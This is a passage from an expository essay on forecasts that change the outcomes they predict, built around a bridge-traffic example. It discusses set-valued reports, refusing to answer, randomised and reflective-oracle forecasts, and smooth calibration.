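The city could print "unpredictable" as a third possible outcome, but that entry could also be wrong. Yanofsky explains why a similar idea fails for the liar paradox, the sentence "this sentence is false". Even if we call that sentence meaningless, instead of true or false, the problem returns with a sentence that calls itself false or meaningless. If this new sentence is meaningless, then what it claims is correct, so it is true. At the bridge, an official might respond to the word "unpredictable" by closing the road, which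 would make a jam impossible and the entry wrong. An entry that makes no claim about the outcome can't be wrong in this way, but it leaves the map incomplete.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To predict how people will react to a map, an oracle needs a model of what they believe about one another, and perhaps about the oracle. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found that such models have their own diagonal paradox. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) restate the paradox in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* and show how it relates to Lawvere's theorem.

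The paradox depends on the difference between believing and assuming. Ann believes a claim about Bob if it holds in every state of mind she thinks he might be in. She assumes the claim if, in addition, every state where it holds is one she thinks he might be in, so she believes nothing about his state of mind beyond what the claim implies.

Say that Ann doubts Bob if, in every state she thinks he might be in, he has ruled out her actual state of mind. In other words, she thinks his picture of her is wrong. Suppose there is at least one state she thinks he might be in, and she believes that Bob assumes that she doubts him. Does she doubt him?

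If Ann doubts Bob, her state is one of the doubting states. She believes that Bob considers all of those possible, so she doesn't think he has ruled hers out, which means she doesn't doubt him. If she doesn't doubt him, then in at least one state she thinks he might be in, he considers her actual state possible. But she believes that he considers only doubting states possible, so hers must be one of them, which means she doubts him. Each answer implies the other, so Ann can't believe that Bob considers all the doubting states possible and no others.

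So no model of two people can be complete, where a complete model has, for every claim expressible in its own first-order language, a state in which one person assumes that claim about the other. Abramsky and Zvesper show that the argument reduces to Lawvere's if we link Ann's states through Bob's. Her state x is linked to her state y if, in x, she thinks Bob might be in a state where he considers y possible. They extend the result to longer chains, in which Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes something.

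Brandenburger and Keisler also constructed complete models for a language without negation, in which nobody can say that another person's assumption is wrong. Abramsky and Zvesper trace the existence of these models to a theorem that guarantees a fixed point for any operation that preserves order, even if it jumps. The same theorem explains why a correct forecast still exists when depositors panic at 50%, even though their reaction jumps at that point.

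So an oracle can't have a model that covers every belief people could describe about one another. It may still have a good model of the drivers at one bridge, who probably hold only a few of those beliefs.

### Whether such audiences are artificial

An obvious objection is that no real audience behaves like the one in the diagonal argument, which looks up what each possible report predicts about its own publication and then does the opposite.

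The objection to the general result is fair. That result matters mainly to someone who claims that one report format can describe any audience correctly. A city that wants a map of one bridge can ignore most of the audiences the argument allows.

But the city's problem requires far less than the general argument. It arises from a single report and a single entry, and drivers can falsify that entry without knowing that it refers to itself.

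Yanofsky mentions the puzzle of a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves. The usual solution is that no such village exists. Similarly, in the bridge case, no complete, correct report exists, and the drivers who rule it out may be ordinary.

Work on voting gives some indirect support. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, observe that people rarely apply diagonal arguments outside logic and computer science. They connect Gödel's theorem with Kenneth Arrow's proof that no ranked voting method can meet certain fairness conditions without making one voter a dictator. The contradictions in their account come from majority cycles, which can arise with only three voters. If the voters rank three candidates as ABC, BCA and CAB, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Ordinary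 preferences can therefore produce a related kind of impossibility, but this is not evidence about how people respond to forecasts.

A better reply is that people often want a forecast so that they can prevent what it predicts. The road official who opens a second crossing at entries of 50% or more can also make the own-publication entry wrong, even if no driver reads it. If habit would produce a jam with probability 60%, any entry of 50% or more leads her to open the crossing, which lowers the probability to 20%. Any entry below 50% leaves it at 60%. No entry is correct, even though the official has only done her job, and a few lines of software could do the same.

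How much this matters depends on how well the prevention works. If opening the second crossing cut the probability only to 45%, an entry of 50% would be wrong by five points, and few people would mind. If it cut the probability to 20%, the city's best entry would be just under 50%. The crossing would then stay closed, and the entry would be wrong by about 10 points.

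## Reports that say less than a full map

Suppose a road official opens a second crossing whenever the stated risk of a jam is 50% or more, and opening it lowers the risk from 60% to 20%. Any exact figure the city publishes for a morning with no forecast will then be wrong, because the risk will be 20% if the figure is 50% or more and 60% if it is lower. The city can still truthfully say that "the probability of a jam will be either 20% or 60%." This tells drivers less than a single figure would, but it stays true after they read it.

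### A set in place of a number

Heitzig designed set-valued reports for a different problem, in which an oracle has several correct forecasts to choose from. Whichever one it announces will be correct, so by choosing, the oracle decides an outcome it was only asked to predict. He proposes removing this choice by having the oracle announce a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule. The rule also works when no single forecast is correct.

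Let C be the set the oracle announces, and let f(C) be the probability of the event after that announcement. If C contains one number, f is the familiar response map. The empty set, ∅, stands for refusing to answer, so f(∅) is the probability of the event when the oracle gives no answer.

Heitzig rejects the obvious requirement, that f(C) be one of the values in C, as too weak. The set of all probabilities, [0, 1], always meets it. The sets {10%} and {90%} both meet it whenever those forecasts are self-consistent, so the oracle again has to choose between them. The requirement also ignores readers who act on only part of the announced set.

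He calls a set strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

C contains every probability that can result when readers of the report adopt all, part or none of C, and no other probabilities.

### Why a smallest answer always exists

For any set C, let F(C) be the set of reactions to all its subsets:

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A set C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. If we add values to C, it keeps its old subsets and gains new ones, so F(C) may gain values but never loses any. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F therefore has a fixed point, and one of its fixed points is a subset of all the others.

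To see why, call a set C safe if F(C) lies inside C. The interval [0, 1] is safe because it contains every probability. Let S be the intersection of all safe sets. For each safe set C, S lies inside C, so F(S) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. F(S) therefore lies inside S, so S is safe. Applying F again, F(F(S)) lies inside F(S), so F(S) is also safe and must contain S. Hence F(S) = S. Any other fixed point is also safe, so it contains S.

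This argument doesn't require f to be continuous, so it covers audiences whose reactions change abruptly. The smallest set is never empty, because it must contain f(∅), the reaction to silence.

To find the smallest set, the oracle starts from ∅ and applies F repeatedly. The first round gives {f(∅)}, and each later round adds the reactions to every subset of the values found so far. If probabilities can take only finitely many values, the set stops growing after finitely many rounds.

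### The start-up

Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too, and a confident answer brings in money and effort. Without any forecast, the company succeeds with probability 40%. After a forecast p, the probability is

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1),

so forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% are self-consistent. If the oracle announces several values, the founder reacts to the midpoint m of their range, but a wide range unsettles her. With w for the width of the range,

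f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

which pulls the outcome towards 40% as the range widens.

The first round gives {40%}. A forecast of 40% leads to about 31%, so the second round adds 31%. The third adds 23%, which is the reaction to 31% alone, and 27%, which is the reaction to 31% and 40% together. Continuing on a fine grid, Heitzig gets every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%.

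Either 80% or 90% would be a correct forecast, but this answer leaves both out because reactions that start from 40% drift down towards 10%. Heitzig offers a variant that starts from both the silent baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the start-up, it gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. He calls the choice between the two rules "a real modelling decision". The designers now have to make that choice, but they can make it publicly before anyone asks a question.

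If the oracle may announce only intervals, its report no longer contains scattered points. Heitzig assumes that g is continuous and never decreases, and that the reaction to a range always lies among the reactions to its individual values. He proves that the smallest interval then runs from the silent baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by repeatedly correcting that baseline. If the founder reacted only to the midpoint and didn't mind wide ranges, the oracle would tell her 10% to 40%.

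A small change in the baseline, the probability of success without a forecast, can change this answer a lot. If the company's baseline is 79%, the interval is 10% to 79%. If the baseline is 81%, the interval is 81% to 90%.

A simpler rule would be to publish every reaction that any report could cause, which for the start-up means 5% to 95%. Heitzig objects that this set contains every strongly self-consistent set, so people learn almost nothing from it. It also usually contains values that can't occur once people have read it. The result is 5% only if the founder adopts a forecast of 0%, which is outside the published range. If she adopts any forecast from within that range, the result lies between about 7.5% and 93.3%.

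### Sets at the bridge

Now apply the method to the bridge, where no single forecast is correct. Suppose that silence leads to a jam with probability 50%, and that drivers judge a set by the midpoint of its range. The first round gives {50%}. Drivers who hear 50% alone stay away, which leads to 20%, so the second round gives {20%, 50%}. Hearing 20%, alone or together with 50%, brings them to the bridge and leads to 80%. The third round therefore gives {20%, 50%, 80%}, and no part of that set leads anywhere new:

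| Part of the report that drivers adopt | Midpoint | Probability of a jam |
|---|---|---|
| None of it | – | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% and 50% | 35% | 80% |
| 20% and 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% and 80% | 65% | 20% |
| All three | 50% | 20% |

If the oracle announces all three values, drivers take the midpoint and stay away, so the probability becomes 20%, which is in the set. All three values belong in the answer no matter how drivers judge larger sets, because a forecast of 50% leads to 20% and a forecast of 20% leads to 80%. With the earlier baseline of 60% for silent mornings, the answer is {20%, 60%, 80%}.

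The report is true, but it is hardly better than the one Heitzig rejected. No report can produce any other probability at this bridge, so even the smallest answer lists every possible reaction. The oracle can also calculate that this report will lead to 20%, but it doesn't announce that. If it did, drivers would come and the probability would be 80%.

The report can be false if drivers disagree, because the function f assumes that everybody adopts the same part of the set. Suppose a quarter of the drivers settle on 20% and the rest on 80%. Averaging the two groups as before gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 35%, which isn't one of the three values. An interval from 20% to 80% would cover this case. It is equivalent to giving the least wrong single forecast, 50%, with its error of 30 points.

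Intervals are also easier to work with. An oracle with 127 possible forecasts could announce about 1.7 × 10³⁸ sets and would have to predict the reaction to each, but there are only 8,128 intervals. Rounding can make an entry in a map false, but if the oracle rounds an interval's lower end down and its upper end up at every step, the final interval is only wider and still contains every reaction to its parts.

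A set can be a poor choice where a correct forecast exists. At the tunnel, 50% is the only forecast that is exactly right. If silence leads to a probability of 60% there, the interval method starts with 60% and adds 42%, the probability that results from announcing 60%. It then stops, because forecasts from 42% to 60% lead to probabilities between 42% and about 56%, which are all inside the interval. The oracle would announce "42% to 60%" although it could have announced 50%. Since the oracle doesn't have to choose between several correct forecasts here, announcing a set only loses precision.

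### When only the whole range is left

The width of the answer depends on which probabilities the audience can produce. Drivers at the bridge can produce only three. If people could produce any probability, and always chose one outside the announced set C unless C contained them all, then f(C) would lie outside C for every set except [0, 1]. A strongly self-consistent set must contain f(C), so only [0, 1] can qualify, and it does because the theorem guarantees that some set qualifies.

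"The probability is between 0 and 1" is true of every event, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to drive. These people react to sets the way the audience in the diagonal argument reacts to single entries. Heitzig points out that his method gives [0, 1] only if every strongly self-consistent set is [0, 1], so the uninformative answer comes from the question, not from a fault in the method.

Such freedom is more plausible when the report lists possible outcomes instead of probabilities. Suppose the police publish a list of streets where a burglar may strike next. The burglar can read it and choose a street that isn't on it, so only a list of every street is certain to be right.

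Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, find a similar limit for forecasters who have to learn the audience's reaction from data. Conformal prediction uses past cases to build sets of outcomes that contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They measure feedback by a number L, which bounds how far the probability of any event can shift when the predictor changes by a given amount. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no method using a finite amount of data can guarantee, for every possible audience, that the set both contains the true outcome with the chosen probability and excludes at least one outcome.

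The proof compares two audiences that are almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam in one town is always one percentage point above the forecast, up to a maximum of 99%, and in another town it is always one point below, down to a minimum of 1%. The only self-consistent forecasts are 99% in the first town and 1% in the second, so a forecaster who wants to be right 90% of the time should list only "jam" in the first and only "clear" in the second. But to tell which town she is in after forecasting 50%, she has to distinguish a probability of 51% from one of 49%. For any number of mornings she observes, the gap could be made small enough for her to miss it, so the only safe list contains both outcomes.

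This is a limit on learning, because a forecaster who already knew which town she was in could leave an outcome out. If the audience avoids every set, even a forecaster who knows f exactly will fail. When L is below 1, informative sets are possible but require roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is four times as much at L = 0.5 and a hundred times as much at 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro also simulated loan applicants who change their details to suit a lender's model. A standard method that aimed for 90% accuracy fell well below it as the manipulation increased. Their own method stayed close to 90%, but only by giving wider ranges.

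### Refusing to answer

An oracle can avoid false predictions by making none. The Scientist AI can output "no prediction", which Bengio and colleagues suggest could trigger a safe fallback policy. But people also react to silence, which is why every strongly self-consistent set contains f(∅), the outcome when the oracle reports nothing.

Heitzig reads f(∅) as what happens when people have no information. That is right only if people learn nothing from the oracle's silence, but if the oracle is silent for a reason, they may be able to infer it.

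Suppose a newspaper prints a daily forecast of a bank run but withholds it when printing it would make a run more likely. Of every 100 days, 95 are calm and 5 are troubled. The newspaper withholds its forecast on four of the troubled days, and technical faults prevent publication on two calm days. A depositor who finds no forecast can work out that the probability of a troubled day is 4/6, or about 67%, compared with 5% on an average day. The missing forecast may well lead her to withdraw her money.

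The newspaper could hide why a forecast is missing by also withholding forecasts on randomly chosen calm days. If it withholds them on 19 calm days in all, the probability that a missing forecast means trouble is 4/23, or about 17%. But readers lose 19 forecasts that would have done no harm.

Reactions to silence also affect the Scientist AI's guardrail, which compares the harm of releasing an answer with the harm of giving none. If silence already raises the probability of a run to 40%, a forecast that also leads to a 40% probability passes because it adds no harm. Designers therefore need to know that silence does little harm before they use it as the baseline.

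### Forecasts chosen at random

If the oracle at the bridge tosses a coin each morning to choose between announcing 49% and 51%, its forecasts are right on average. But each forecast is off by 31 points, because the true probability is 80% when it announces 49% and 20% when it announces 51%.

Perdomo accepts forecasts like these if they pass a collection of tests. Each test gives every forecast p a weight c(p), multiplies the forecast's error by that weight, and checks that the average is close to zero. At the bridge the average is

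0.5 × 0.31 × c(49%) − 0.5 × 0.31 × c(51%) = 0.155 × [c(49%) − c(51%)].

In a test that counts only the mornings with a 49% forecast, the average error is 15.5 points. If the weights can differ by no more than the forecasts do, c(49%) and c(51%) differ by at most 0.02, and the average error is at most 0.3 points. Perdomo's guarantee for arbitrary finite collections of tests requires weights that change continuously with the forecast. The coin therefore passes because the tests give 49% and 51% nearly the same weight, even though drivers react differently to the two forecasts.

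Perdomo also proves that forecasts can match outcomes perfectly and still explain none of the variation in them. Suppose each student graduates with exactly the probability their school announces. If the school announces 50% for everyone, half graduate and the forecasts are correct, but they don't help anyone tell who will graduate. Announcing 100% for everyone would be just as correct, and everyone would graduate.

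Entries in a map can be random too. When 75% of the bridge's drivers read the map, no entry for a low announcement is correct. The city could print 49% a third of the time and 51% otherwise. Printing 49% leads to an 80% probability of a jam, and printing 51% leads to a 35% probability. The bridge then jams half the time, which matches the average entry of about 50%. Each entry is still wrong, the first by 31 points and the second by 16.

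### Reflective oracles

Random answers can also remove the contradictions of self-reference. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about computer programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Given a program and a probability p, the oracle answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with probability above p and "no" if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

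Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering "no" fails in the same way. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rule permits random answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can follow the rule for all such programs, as long as they are sure to finish.

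At the bridge, drivers could ask the oracle whether the probability of a jam is above 50%. If it answers "yes" with probability q, the probability of a jam is 0.8 − 0.6q, which is 50% when q is one half. Answering "yes" at random half the time is therefore consistent, but only with the probability before the oracle has answered. Once the radio broadcasts "yes", everyone stays away and the probability is 20%.

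The forecasts are more accurate if each driver gets her own answer. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that separate questions receive independent random answers. Suppose the bridge's oracle privately gives half the drivers a forecast of 49% and the other half a forecast of 51%. The two groups' reactions average out to a 50% probability of a jam, so each driver's forecast is within one point of the truth. No public forecast at this bridge can come within 30 points.

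The arrangement can continue even if drivers learn how it works. A driver who does will calculate that the probability is 50%. If driving and staying at home are equally good for her at that risk, she loses nothing by acting on the number she received. The arrangement is then a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only her own choice. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose their actions with a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium.

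But it fails if a newspaper publishes one of the two numbers, or if a single official decides whether to open a second crossing, because there is no crowd to average over. The problem of choosing can also return, since every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. A follow-up, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), constructs strategies that a program can approach by repeatedly revising its answers. Some of these strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know what game they are in.

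### Calibration when forecasts leak

A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated even if an opponent controls the weather, provided the opponent acts before seeing that day's forecast.

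Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, ask what happens if the person who controls the weather sees the forecast before deciding whether it rains. He can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so the forecaster's error is always at least 50 percentage points. Randomising no longer protects her, because he reacts to the forecast she has drawn.

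Foster and Hart's remedy is to judge nearby forecasts together, which they call smooth calibration. Suppose a forecaster announces 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but it rains on 90 of the 300 days overall, which is exactly 30%. Against an opponent who makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%, she can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. It then rains every other day, so she is smoothly calibrated.

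Some procedure without randomness provably guarantees smooth calibration against every opponent, including one who knows each forecast in advance. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simpler proof for a closely related standard. Each day, the forecaster chooses a number so that today's error will tend to offset her past errors, whatever the weather turns out to be. They call this "backcasting" because the forecaster doesn't need to know what will happen. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that an oracle understands traffic.

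Foster and Hart argue that decision-makers lose little under the weaker standard, because someone who responds gradually to a forecast, as the tunnel's drivers do, will act almost the same after 49.99% as after 50.01%. When an audience's reaction is fixed and continuous, a smoothly calibrated procedure must also produce forecasts close to self-consistent ones most of the time. At the tunnel, its forecasts would settle near 50%, even if the forecaster initially knew nothing about f. This partly answers Palacio-Vera's worry that a correct forecast might exist without anybody finding it.

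The bridge's drivers respond to those two numbers in opposite ways. An oracle that alternated between them would be smoothly calibrated, but each forecast would be wrong by about 30 points. So the weaker standard doesn't give drivers an accurate forecast at the bridge, where they can't get one any other way.

### Showing the map to a few people

The city could also keep its original table and limit who reads it. If all other drivers take the forecast at face value, each entry is wrong by 60 points times the share of drivers who read the table. If the city accepts an error of one point, it can show the table to up to one driver in 60, or about 166 of 10,000. Reviewers could check the entries against the traffic, and the engineer could use them to redesign the road.

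Limiting the table to a few readers is safe only if they have little influence. The official who controls the second crossing can make an entry wrong by herself, and a taxi company that passes the table to its drivers can turn a few readers into many. At a bank, a reviewer who sees an entry of 90% has a reason to withdraw her own money before anyone else finds out. The reviewers' verdict can also change f, because more drivers may believe the oracle's forecasts if the reviewers announce that it is reliable.

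The city can let more drivers read the map if it prints the self-consistent one, which exists as long as fewer than half of the drivers read it. But that map is correct only because the other drivers haven't read it. If 25% read it and the oracle announces 30%, the other 75% believe that figure, and most of them drive to the bridge because of it.
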